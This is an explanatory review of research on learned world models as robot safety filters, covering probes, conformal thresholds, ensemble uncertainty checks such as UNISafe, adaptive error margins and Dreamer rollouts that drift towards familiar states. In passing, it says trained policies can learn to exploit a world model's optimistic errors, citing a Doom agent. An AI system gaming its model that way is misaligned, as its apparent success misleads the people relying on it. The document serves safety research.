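| Perfect | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Neither of the first two probes ever gives a probability above 50%, so both label every frame safe and are right 90% of the time. But the second gives higher probabilities to the frames that contain most of the danger, so a filter could catch them by intervening at a probability of, say, 30%.

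In the wax task, the score was 0.221 for colour images, 0.801 for thermal images and 0.853 for both. These values are rough, since they come from 40 held-out recordings, of which only four were left for the final measurement. The simulated vehicle gave a similar result with 400 test recordings:

| Images | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.182 | 86.4% | 73.8% |
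| Thermal | 0.909 | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| Both | 0.903 | 98.1% | 97.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe frames and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so always answering "safe" scores 50%. It shows the weakness of colour more clearly than plain accuracy does, but the information score separates the two cameras most clearly. Adding a camera cannot reduce the information in the images, so the slight drop from 0.909 to 0.903 must come from the encoder, the probe or the limited data.

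A low score suggests that the latent state lacks the fact but does not prove it. The encoder's features may contain the fact in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. The probe also uses only the features for the current image, whereas the latent state can carry information from earlier images, so in principle a model could estimate temperature from how long the pan had been on the plate.

### Comparing imagined safety with real safety

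The second diagnostic tests the forecasts themselves. The model receives the start of a held-out recording and imagines what follows from the recorded actions, up to 16 steps in all. A classifier labels the imagined outcome safe or unsafe, and Kim and colleagues compare that label with what happened. This yes-or-no version of the cost gap counts missed dangers and false alarms separately, so they cannot cancel each other out.

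The table below gives the results for the simulated vehicle as shares of all cases. The first two rows report tests of whether the latent state reveals present danger after five frames, and the last two report tests of open-loop forecasts.

| Test | Images | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | Colour | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| Present state | Both | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Forecast | Colour | 1.2% | 8.9% |
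| Forecast | Both | 1.2% | 3.5% |

With colour alone, the forecasts had two and a half times as many false alarms but no more missed dangers. That fits the vehicle's behaviour, since it did not leave the disc because it predicted failure outside.

Kim and colleagues also summarise each model with an F1 score, which combines both types of error:

$$
F_1 = \frac{2\,TS}{2\,TS + FS + FU}
$$

TS is the share of cases that the model correctly labels safe, FS the share of missed dangers and FU the share of false alarms. Correctly predicted dangers do not appear in the formula, so the score is generous when danger is rare. About a tenth of the wax cases are unsafe. A model that always predicted "safe" would score

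$$
\frac{2 \times 0.9}{2 \times 0.9 + 0.1} \approx 0.947
$$

without predicting a single failure. If the formula counted correctly predicted dangers in place of correctly predicted safe cases, the same model would score 0.

The rice results look even better on average, with an F1 of 0.988 for colour alone and 0.991 with touch. The published error rates imply that the two models disagreed on only about 1% of the rollouts. When they disagreed, the colour-only model was wrong 75% of the time, and its errors were split almost evenly between missed spills and false alarms. Most of the rollouts were probably easy because rice was already falling or the bottle was far from tipping. The 50 unfiltered tilts were a harder test because they concerned the actions that led to a spill.

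A probe can't replace this comparison of forecasts with outcomes. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that look identical but have different drag. A linear probe could read drag only weakly from one model's latent state, yet that model's predicted glides became shorter with drag at almost exactly the right rate. The probe read drag almost perfectly from another model, which they had trained to encode it, but that model's predicted glides became longer as drag increased, so an engineer relying on the probe alone would have chosen the model with the wrong physics.

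### Thermal images only during training

The simplest remedy is to leave the thermal camera on the wax robot. Where that is too expensive or impractical, Kim and colleagues suggest using the camera only in training. Their third model receives colour images, but its decoder has to reconstruct both the colour and thermal images. At deployment, the robot needs only the colour camera.

| Filter | Lifted the pan | Thermal brightness at intervention (limit 0.75) |
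|---|---|---|
| Colour | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and thermal | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour, with thermal in training only | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The third filter lifted the pan every time, but it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with both cameras. An early intervention interrupts the task while the wax is still safe. With this much variation, some interventions could also come late, since one standard deviation above the average is 0.73, just under the limit.

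Extra training images did not make the colour camera more informative. The new encoder's information score was 0.15, no better than the colour-only model's. The model probably learned what lifting does without learning how hot the wax is. The colour-only model also had safety labels derived from the thermal camera, but these are yes-or-no labels that change only when the wax crosses the limit. A thermal image has 50,176 pixels at the size the model uses, and they darken as the wax cools, which could teach the model that lifting helps at any temperature. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the improvement came from better latent states or better dynamics.

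The 20 successful lifts are much better evidence for the remedy than the new model's F1 score of 0.943. The paper describes that score as close to the 0.986 of the model with both cameras, but it is far closer to the 0.947 of a model that never predicts danger. The new model also made about four times as many errors per case correctly labelled safe as the model with both cameras.

Tan and colleagues' experiments support the idea that what a model has to predict affects what it learns. Their objects differed in stiffness, which barely changes how they move. Stiffness could not be read from a model that received touch readings but did not have to predict them. It was partly readable (0.43, where 1 is a perfect reading) from a model that received only images but had to predict touch. On recordings from a real robot, predicting force from images alone was not enough, and force became readable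 only when the model both received and predicted it.

In *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024) expect reconstructing an extra signal to help when the agent could infer that signal from its remaining sensors. By this reasoning, a touch decoder would probably do little for the rice robot, because a full bottle looks the same as an empty one. They also mention a 2017 project that used thermal cameras to measure liquid levels while training a robot to pour using ordinary camera images.

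Hu and colleagues' own method, Scaffolder, uses the extra sensors more thoroughly. It trains a second world model on all the sensors and trains the policy inside it. At each imagined step, this model predicts the next state and then the readings from the robot's ordinary sensors. The ordinary encoder turns those predicted readings into a latent state, which the policy uses to choose its next action. The policy therefore trains with more accurate dynamics but never relies on a sensor it will lack later. Hu and colleagues tested Scaffolder on ten simulated tasks with a reward but no separate cost.

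*PIGDreamer* applies a similar idea to safety tasks. During training, it gives the critics and the cost predictor access to the simulator's hidden state and pulls the ordinary model's latent state towards one that includes this information. At deployment, it keeps only the ordinary world model and the actor. Better estimates during training can improve the policy, but the deployed robot still cannot tell which of two identical-looking situations it is in.

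### Thresholds that allow for poor forecasts

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues left the world models unchanged and adjusted the filters' thresholds by conformal prediction. They aimed to let through at most 12% of the action sequences that would cause a spill. As in the maze experiment, the threshold comes from recorded failures, and here it is the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities. A new spill is equally likely to fall at any position among the recorded ones, so the chance that its probability is below the threshold is at most

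$$
\frac{6}{51} \approx 11.8\%
$$

The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, so the colour-only filter has to stop the robot whenever the predicted chance of a spill reaches 2%. Kim and colleagues then tested each filter on 50 full bottles and 50 empty ones.

| Model | Full bottles poured | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

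Both filters let through 7 of 50 full bottles (14%), slightly above the 12% target but well within the margin of error. Without touch information, the colour-only filter also blocked most pours with empty bottles, which the robot could have tilted safely. It allowed 18% of them, hardly more than it allowed with full bottles, while the filter with touch allowed 60%. A filter that ignored the camera and let through a random 12% of all pours would meet the same safety target.

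Mootz and colleagues prove that this type of limit holds for any latent state, however poor, and their maze experiment shows how the drawbacks grow as the limit becomes stricter. They calibrated one filter that received only the ball's position and speed, and another that also received the block's position.

| Limit on accepted hazards | Safe actions refused without the block's position | Safe actions refused with it |
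|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 55.6% | 25.9% |
| 0.2% | 84.0% | 60.0% |

A stricter limit also requires more recorded failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) showed in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that a warning system can guarantee a miss rate of ε with as few as 1/ε examples. A limit of 12% therefore requires about nine failures, and a limit of 1% about 100. Fifty rice spills do little harm, but few laboratories could accept the damage from 100 real collisions. Luo and colleagues simulate the robot and its surroundings, though the guarantee then depends on how closely the simulated failures resemble real ones.

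## Imagined escapes from failures the model never saw

Engineers need recorded failures both to set a filter's threshold and to train the world model. If no recording shows a certain kind of failure, the model has no data on what happens next. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model, lacking such data, predicted that the car would move from inside a danger zone to a safe place in one step. Such an error is especially harmful to a latent safety filter because the filter learns by searching imagined futures for a way out of danger.

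### Keeping the worst moment

The wax robot's filter follows a design introduced in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) for failures that are easy to see but hard to write down as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. The robot can pull the bag so hard that no later movement will prevent a spill, even though no sweet has fallen yet, so the filter has to intervene before that point.

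The design starts with a failure classifier, ℓ, which gives each latent state z a positive score if it is safe and a negative one if it is a failure. People label the recorded images, and training minimises

$$
\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\ \delta - \ell(z)) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}} \max(0,\ \delta + \ell(z))
$$

The first sum penalises safe states that score below a small positive number δ, and the second penalises failures that score above −δ. Each sum is an average over its own class, so the failures together count as much as the safe states, even when there are far fewer of them.

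The classifier recognises only failures that have already happened. To look ahead, Nakamura and colleagues train a safety value, V, that satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

$$
V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}
$$

Here z′ is the latent state the world model predicts after action a, and 𝔼 averages over the model's random predictions. The maximum picks the action with the highest expected future value, and the minimum takes the lower of the present score and that future value. V is therefore the lowest score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative V means the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does.

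Suppose that a car passes through three states on its way into a pillar. It scores 0.8 at A, 0.5 at B and −0.6 at C, where it hits the pillar. If it cannot turn, the values follow by working backwards:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(C) &= -0.6 \\
V(B) &= \min\{0.5,\ -0.6\} = -0.6 \\
V(A) &= \min\{0.8,\ -0.6\} = -0.6
\end{aligned}
$$

The average of the three scores is about +0.23, which would hide the crash, whereas V(A) equals the crash's score of −0.6. If the car can also turn at B, towards a state with a value of 0.4, then V(B) = min{0.5, max(−0.6, 0.4)} = 0.4, and V(A) is also 0.4.

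For training, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version of the equation, because it is certain to have a single solution:

$$
V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}
$$

With γ = 0.9 and no turn, V(B) would be −0.49 and V(A) −0.36, so distant failures count for less. In their robot arm experiments, Seo and colleagues raise γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training, which almost removes this effect. A fallback policy learns alongside V to choose the action with the highest value. In their car experiment, Nakamura and colleagues stop each imagined rollout after 25 steps to limit drift.

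At run time, the filter uses the world model to predict the latent state that the proposed action would lead to:

$$
a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(\hat z') > \varepsilon \\ a_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

At B, where the next value is −0.6, a filter with a threshold ε of 0.3 would make the car turn instead of driving straight on.

The design worked reasonably well when the recordings covered the danger. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failed attempt, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter cut the failure rate from 36% to 20%. On a real arm, a deliberately poor policy spilled Skittles from a bag 63.6% less often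 with the filter. Judging from the published percentages, that was 4 spills in 15 attempts instead of 11.

The abrupt switch between policies can disrupt the task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) want to correct actions smoothly instead, but found that the values current methods learn are unsuitable for this. One reason is that training only on the fallback policy's behaviour makes the values inaccurate for the actions the task policy proposes.

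### The car that jumped to safety

Seo and colleagues give the example of a car that drives at a constant speed and can only go straight or turn left or right. It has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the world model's training data contain no examples of the car entering the rectangle. When the imagined car drove into the rectangle, the model placed it in a safe spot outside. No steering command can produce this jump, so it is a hallucination. The jump is visible in the imagined frames, but Seo and colleagues do not report how often it happened.

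To see what one such jump does to the safety value, let C now be a state inside the rectangle. In reality, driving straight on from B leads to C, with a value of −0.6. In the model, it leads to a safe place with a value of 0.7. Without a turn, the calculation becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(B) &= \min\{0.5,\ 0.7\} = 0.5 \\
V(A) &= \min\{0.8,\ 0.5\} = 0.5
\end{aligned}
$$

One false transition has raised both values from −0.6 to 0.5, so the filter lets the car drive on. If the imagined car first appears inside the rectangle and jumps a step later, the outcome depends on the failure classifier. A negative score for the rectangle would keep V negative, but the classifier has no examples to learn that score from.

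Adding the turn makes things worse. The fallback policy learns to drive into the rectangle because the imagined escape has a value of 0.7 and the turn has only 0.4. Even if the filter intervened, it would hand control to a policy that steers towards the danger.

Because V takes the maximum over actions, a transition that the model wrongly predicts to be safe raises V whenever it beats the real alternatives. A transition wrongly predicted to be dangerous usually does less harm, since it doesn't affect V as long as another action is safe. The search for the safest action therefore favours the model's optimistic mistakes, much as evolution did in the Doom agent. The wax robot was an exception because only one action, lifting the pan, could help, and the model's prediction for that action was wrong.

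In the purple rectangle the model lacked data on a failure, but missing data on an escape can make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained a car's world model on recordings with no right turns, and the resulting filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

### Why the filter has to check the action too

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, treats a transition as a failure if the world model has too little data to predict it. They freeze the trained world model and train an ensemble of five or ten smaller networks to predict its next latent state from the current latent state and the action. The networks start from different random weights, and their predictions should agree where the recordings contain many similar transitions and differ where they contain none.

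Each network predicts a mean and a variance, which helps to separate lack of data from chance. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the outcome is random but the networks agree about it. UNISafe measures epistemic uncertainty, u, with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the entropy (spread) of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones. For two networks that predict a single number with the same variance σ² and means Δ apart, the formula reduces to

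$$
u = \ln 2 - \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}\big)
$$

If the means are equal, u is zero however large the variance. If they are 1 apart, u is 0.12 when σ is 1 and 0.67 when σ is 0.25. The same difference in means gives a larger u when both networks predict a narrow range of outcomes.

Checking only the predicted state would miss the car's jump, because the safe spot outside the rectangle looks like many places in the recordings. The combination of state and action that led there is unfamiliar.

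Seo and colleagues tested this with 1,000 recordings of a car that never left the middle of its area. They counted everything beyond a certain line as a failure, so the training data contained no failures. They knew the car's true dynamics, so they could calculate which states were safe. Below, "missed dangers" are the share of unsafe states that a filter rated safe, and "false alarms" are the share of safe states it rated unsafe.

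| Uncertainty measure | Missed dangers | False alarms | Test drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the predicted state is | 43.8% | 0.7% | 64.0% |
| How common the state and action are together | 12.3% | 1.9% | 76.9% |
| Largest variance predicted by any network | 11.9% | 21.5% | 79.0% |
| Spread of the networks' means | 2.8% | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| UNISafe's disagreement | 4.9% | 6.9% | 96.7% |

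The methods in the first two rows use the same type of density model, so comparing them gives the most direct measure of the effect of including the action. Including it cut missed dangers by almost three-quarters. UNISafe missed slightly more dangers than the simple spread of means, but it raised fewer false alarms and kept more test drives safe.

### A threshold that needs no failures

UNISafe adds the uncertainty to the failure score:

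$$
\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon_u - u)\}
$$

The score turns negative when u exceeds the threshold ε_u, and κ controls how steeply it falls. In the example, suppose the imagined jump has an uncertainty of 1.2, the threshold is 0.5 and κ is 1. The safe-looking place then scores min{0.7, −0.7} = −0.7. The turn at B, worth 0.4, is again the best action, and the fallback policy learns to turn. With a separate alarm at run time instead, the fallback policy would still have learned from the false escape.

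Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on familiar data, because they cannot calibrate on failures that nobody has recorded. For the car, they take 500 held-out trajectories and find, for each one, the value of u that 95% of its steps stay below. The threshold is the 476th smallest of these values. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of keeping at least 95% of its steps within the threshold.

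The rice robot's threshold limited the share of spills that the filter would miss. UNISafe's threshold instead limits false alarms on familiar data, with no guarantee of how many unfamiliar failures the filter will catch. The threshold still strongly affects that number. In the car test, raising it by 0.3 increased missed dangers from 4.9% to 56.1%, while lowering it by 0.3 roughly doubled false alarms, to 14.8%.

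At run time, UNISafe replaces an action if the action's uncertainty exceeds the threshold or the next state's safety value is too low. Seo and colleagues describe another version that stops the robot and asks for human help if the fallback action is also too uncertain. This covers cases where no available action is familiar, such as when the camera view differs greatly from the training images.

### What the uncertainty check gained and cost

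In a second car experiment, the recordings did include some failures. Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 expert drives that avoided a circular obstacle with 50 random drives, some of which hit it. Adding the uncertainty check reduced the share of dangers the filter missed from 30% to 5%. The published accuracies imply that false alarms rose from about 2% to about 7%. From 181 difficult starts, with the car facing the obstacle, the share of safe drives rose from 63% to 82%. Across all roughly 10,000 safe starts, it fell from 98% to 97%.

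The uncertainty check is useful mainly when the recordings contain too few failures. With no random drives, it raised the filter's balanced accuracy from 50% to 84%. With 500 random drives, which added more failures, the filter reached 97% with or without the check.

In the next task, which was harder to model, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 attempts by a DreamerV3 policy, then tested each filter on that policy from 1,000 random starts.

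| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| No uncertainty check | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with spread of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter without an uncertainty check, but it replaced about five times as many actions and left more attempts unfinished. Using the spread of means led to slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but many more unfinished attempts. Some of the replaced actions may have been harmless, but the table does not show how many, because Seo and colleagues could not calculate the true safe set for this task.

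Seo and colleagues also tried two pessimistic methods, CQL and COMBO, which use no uncertainty estimate and instead lower the values of all actions that were rare in the recordings. They failed in 33% and 41% of attempts. With a different task policy, which had learned from 200 safe demonstrations, the filter without an uncertainty check raised failures from 44% to 51%, compared with 15% for UNISafe. An overrated fallback policy could explain this, and Seo and colleagues show that filter intervening late with abrupt, unsafe movements. UNISafe left 28% of the attempts with this task policy unfinished.

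Another comparison used the uncertainty estimate only as a reward penalty while training the task policy. That policy failed in 63% of attempts on its own and in 26% with UNISafe as a filter. As with cost, enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

### Fifty collapsing Jenga towers

In the real-robot test, an arm had to pull an orange block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. Seo and colleagues recorded 720 trajectories with two cameras: 480 successes, 150 random movements that did not touch the tower, and 90 failures, which are too few to cover the many ways a tower can fall.

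Seo and colleagues then took 50 recorded action sequences that had each made the tower collapse and replayed them through the filters. With UNISafe, the tower fell in 4 of the 50 replays (8%). Without the uncertainty check, it fell in 41 (82%). The gap is too large to be chance. They had even given the filter without the check a stricter safety threshold (0.2 instead of 0.05) to make up for its inflated values.

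The replays measured real outcomes, but all 50 sequences were dangerous, so they cannot show how often UNISafe would block a safe one. The evidence that it is not too cautious comes from a separate demonstration, in which a person controlling the arm through UNISafe could still tilt and pull blocks carefully. Seo and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for that demonstration. They also kept the block arrangement fixed, and the filter could recognise a tower built differently as unfamiliar but could not reliably protect it.

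The filter can also prevent failure more easily in a replay than with a live policy. Once it has changed the arm's path, the remaining recorded actions no longer match the tower's position, so the arm may miss it. A person or a trained policy would detect that the block was still in place and try again.

### When familiar actions have new results

Ensemble disagreement can reveal gaps in the recordings, but not that the world has changed since they were made. Cao and Bansal (2026) showed this in *When World Models Lie* with a car whose speed rises by half in a slippery zone. They had trained its world model on 1,500 drives without such a zone. The car's positions and steering commands were familiar, and the networks in the ensemble had all learned the same ordinary dynamics, so they made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and in the run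 shown in the paper, it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can also fade over a long rollout.

A filter can instead check its predictions against what happens. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, object that UNISafe can keep a robot out of unfamiliar regions that are safe. Their filter, ACoFi, starts with an ordinary safety value. After each action, it compares the value it predicted with one recomputed from the next image, and raises its threshold if the prediction was too optimistic. In a car simulation and a Safety Gymnasium task, ACoFi had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold.

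On the slippery ground, ACoFi's error signal stayed at zero for several steps and the car crashed. Both of the values it compares come from a network trained inside the wrong world model, and they can agree with each other while both are wrong. Cao and Bansal instead measure the error before it passes through the safety value, as the distance between the prior, ẑ, and the posterior, z:

$$
e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert
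$$

The filter collects these errors and derives a radius q from them. It then searches all latent states within that distance of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value that it finds:

$$
\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert \,\le\, \min(q,\,q_{\max})} V(z)
$$

If recent predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost like the original. If they have been poor, the filter may find a dangerous state nearby and intervene earlier. In one simulated run, an arm was carrying a globe past a vase. A decoder drew the worst state the search found, which showed the vase toppling.

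#### How fast the margin grows

The radius depends on a running error allowance, α, which starts at 0.2 in the arm experiments. The filter sets q so that a share of about 1 − α of the past errors lies within it, and then updates α:

$$
\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + 0.05\,(0.2 - m_t)
$$

Here m is 1 if the latest error exceeded q and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers α by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01, so in the long run about one prediction in five falls outside the radius.

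Suppose a robot has made 50 accurate predictions, with α at 0.2, and then reaches slippery ground, where every prediction is badly wrong. After three bad predictions, α has fallen to 0.08, and q still lies among the 50 small errors. After the fourth, α is 0.04 and q jumps to the size of the large errors. At ten steps per second, these four steps take 0.4 seconds. Early in a run, the filter is more conservative because it uses the maximum radius, q_max, until it has collected enough errors.

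Cao and Bansal set q_max from held-out trajectories, in the same way as Seo and colleagues set their uncertainty threshold. They prove that, for a new trajectory like those, the share of steps with an error outside the radius stays within a limit:

$$
\Pr\!\left(\frac{\text{steps outside the radius}}{T} \le \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda}\right) \ge 1 - \alpha_{\text{cal}}
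$$

T is the number of steps, α is the target of 0.2, and λ is the step size of 0.05. For the real robot, Cao and Bansal set both α_traj and α_cal to 0.25. With these values, there is at least a 75% chance that no more than 56% of the errors in a ten-second run at 15 steps per second fall outside the radius. For runs of two seconds or less, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The guarantee also applies to prediction errors rather than accidents, and all the errors outside the radius could occur just before a collision. Cao and Bansal point out that the guarantee may not hold once the filter starts making recovery movements absent from the held-out data.

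#### Rescued tomatoes

In the simulated vase task, Cao and Bansal first tested the filters with the world model's ordinary errors. Their filter had the fewest failures and a similar success rate to the others. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its images, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the lowest failure rate. UNISafe often classified the scene as unfamiliar and stalled, which left many attempts unfinished. Unfinished attempts also increased with Cao and Bansal's filter, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

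In the hardware task, a real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in total. Replaying successful throws tests whether a filter spoils safe behaviour, which the Jenga replays could not test.

All the filters rescued many of the failed throws that resembled the training data. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still worked well. The jerk was an unfamiliar action, so the ensemble detected it. When Cao and Bansal delayed the images by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others. They suspect that the delayed images still looked familiar to the ensemble, although the images no longer matched the arm's actions.

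### Errors that appear too late

Cao and Bansal call their method reactive. It detects a wrong prediction only after the robot has acted on it, so it can't prevent a failure that happens in the first wrongly predicted step. The purple rectangle is such a case. As the car approaches it over familiar ground, every one-step prediction is accurate, so the radius stays small. The error is in the imagined escape further ahead, which has inflated the safety value. The first mismatch between prediction and image appears when the real car is already inside the rectangle. UNISafe can reject that step beforehand because the state and action are unfamiliar, but it gives no warning of slippery ground. A robot could run both checks, though Cao and Bansal test them only against each other.

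A wider margin doesn't improve the fallback policy either. That policy learned in the same world model, so on slippery ground it steers as if the car were moving at its usual speed. The wider margin only makes the filter give it control earlier, which helps if enough distance remains.

The observed error between the predicted and inferred latent states can also be zero when danger is close. If the encoder omits a hazard, as in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, both states lack it, and the error gives no warning until the agent touches the hazard.

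The delay matters more at higher speeds. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and takes 15 images per second covers about 27 cm during the four bad predictions in the earlier example. It needs at least that much room before the hazard, plus the distance the fallback policy needs to stop or turn.

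## Rollouts that look familiar and are wrong: the Dreamer attractor experiment

UNISafe can reject a dangerous step in advance because its networks disagree about unfamiliar transitions. Over a longer imagined rollout, this works only if errors raise disagreement at some point. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger and colleagues tested whether they do in Dreamer-type agents. Rollouts that began in an unfamiliar state soon moved to familiar ones, and the networks agreed again, although the imagined body was still in the wrong position. Rollouts that began in a familiar state went wrong without any rise in disagreement.

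### Fifty imagined steps, replayed in the simulator

The agents learned four control tasks from 64-by-64-pixel images: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah-like robot run, a one-legged robot hop and a two-legged robot run. Berger and colleagues trained five agents per task, each for a million simulator steps, with two versions of the RSSM. One version has Gaussian latent variables, like the first Dreamer, and the other has categorical ones, like DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, but omits most of the other changes in those agents.

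They also trained five networks per agent to predict the next recurrent state from the current latent state and action. The spread of these predictions is the uncertainty estimate, much as in UNISafe. The estimate does not affect the agent's learning.

The experiment's starting points came from running each trained agent from 1,000 random states for 50 steps and recording the disagreement at every step. The ten states with the lowest disagreement became the familiar starts, and the ten with the highest became the unfamiliar ones. The model then imagined ten closed-loop rollouts of 50 steps from each start, and the simulator replayed the actions.

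The decoder that reads body positions is trained together with the world model, so it could alter the latent states it is meant to measure. Agents trained without this decoder scored about the same. The decoded positions also largely matched the decoded images, so the position decoder alone is unlikely to have produced the drift.

### Disagreement returns to normal while the error grows

In rollouts from familiar starts, the position error grew over the 50 steps while disagreement stayed low and flat. In rollouts from unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high and quickly fell to the level of the familiar starts, but the error kept growing. Both versions of the RSSM behaved this way. When a real image corrected the latent state after every step, the error stayed low in rollouts from familiar starts and decreased in those from unfamiliar starts. The images therefore contained enough information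 to locate the body, and the growing error came from predicting many steps without them.

Disagreement depends only on how well the five networks have learned the next transition from the imagined state, not on whether the real robot is in that state. As an invented example, suppose a robot slips into a posture 10 cm from anything in the recordings and stays there, while each imagined step removes 30% of the remaining distance to a familiar posture. If disagreement is a tenth of that distance in centimetres, it falls from 1 to about 0.17 after five imagined steps, although the real robot is still 10 cm from any recorded posture.

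| Step | Imagined distance from a familiar posture | Disagreement | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 1.00 | 0 cm |
| 1 | 7.0 cm | 0.70 | 3.0 cm |
| 2 | 4.9 cm | 0.49 | 5.1 cm |
| 5 | 1.7 cm | 0.17 | 8.3 cm |
| 10 | 0.3 cm | 0.03 | 9.7 cm |

With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm stops at step 2 and stays off while the error almost doubles.

The choice of starts accounts for part of the measured fall in disagreement. Berger and colleagues picked the unfamiliar starts for their extremely high disagreement, so the next values were likely to be lower whatever the model did. The familiar starts had the lowest disagreement, so selection would make it rise afterwards. But it stayed flat even as the error grew, so these starts are better evidence that disagreement does not track accumulated error.

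### The pull towards well-supported states

Berger and colleagues call the familiar regions where the rollouts end up "attractors". To show the pull toward them, they compressed the latent states of the best-scoring agent for each task to two dimensions and drew arrows for the typical movement in each part of the map. A rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main stream of arrows. They drew a similar map for a model that predicts body measurements directly, on a comparable running task in a different environment, but that model's predictions became unstable from an unfamiliar start.

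These maps are weaker evidence than the replayed actions. A two-dimensional map discards most of the latent state, so rollouts that meet on it may still be far apart in other dimensions. The comparison model also differs from the RSSM in its inputs, architecture and training environment. Berger and colleagues describe the maps as qualitative observations and leave a formal account of the mechanism to future work.

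They suspect the cause is how variational autoencoders, the type of network behind the RSSM, organise latent space. If so, better uncertainty estimates alone would not remove the problem. The training loss may also contribute, because it only trains the prior to match posteriors from recordings, so every target the prior learns to predict is a recorded state. Seo and colleagues had noticed something similar in the car that jumped out of the purple rectangle. *MEND* (2026), which looks for errors in individual tokens of a prediction, also starts from the problem that a wrong prediction can be a plausible latent state.

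### Too much reward, and an open question about cost

Berger and colleagues also compared imagined reward with the reward the simulator returned for the same actions. The closed-loop rollouts consistently overestimated reward, whereas one-step predictions from image-corrected states were accurate. This comparison used all the random starts, with 5,000 rollouts per setting, so selecting extreme states did not cause the overestimate.

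The paper links the model's overestimate of reward to the attractor. The four tasks give reward at most steps, and a successful agent's recordings are mostly of good running or hopping. A rollout that drifts towards the states common in those recordings therefore drifts towards high reward. But the policy was trained inside the same model and could have learned to exploit the model's errors, as the Doom agent did. That would produce the same overestimate. Replaying actions from a policy trained outside the model would help separate the two explanations.

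None of the tasks had a cost signal, so the experiment did not measure a cost gap. The gap's likely direction is an inference from the attractor. If a careful agent touches a hazard in 2 of every 1,000 steps, its recordings are almost entirely safe, and a rollout drawn towards them could omit a collision that the real robot would have. For an agent that crashes often, rollouts could instead add collisions, because its recordings contain many of them.

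*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) reports a replay test of a world model's reward predictions for a simulated car. The car receives camera images and laser distance readings, and a collision or leaving the road brings a penalty of 40. The world model was given the starting states and actions from 512 recorded drives, and five imagined steps were compared with the recordings. The average reward error rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth. Large penalties were more common in the imagined drives than in the recorded ones, so the model overestimated danger overall. This comparison uses only totals, however, so the model could still have missed individual crashes.

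This does not contradict Berger and colleagues. The driving test replayed recorded actions, so the policy could not steer imagined drives towards favourable errors. The test also measured rare penalties instead of frequent reward. Other results in *Dreamer-SAC* do suggest overestimated value. Lengthening the imagined rollouts from 5 steps to 20 raised the critics' estimates but lowered the real return from 371 to 286.

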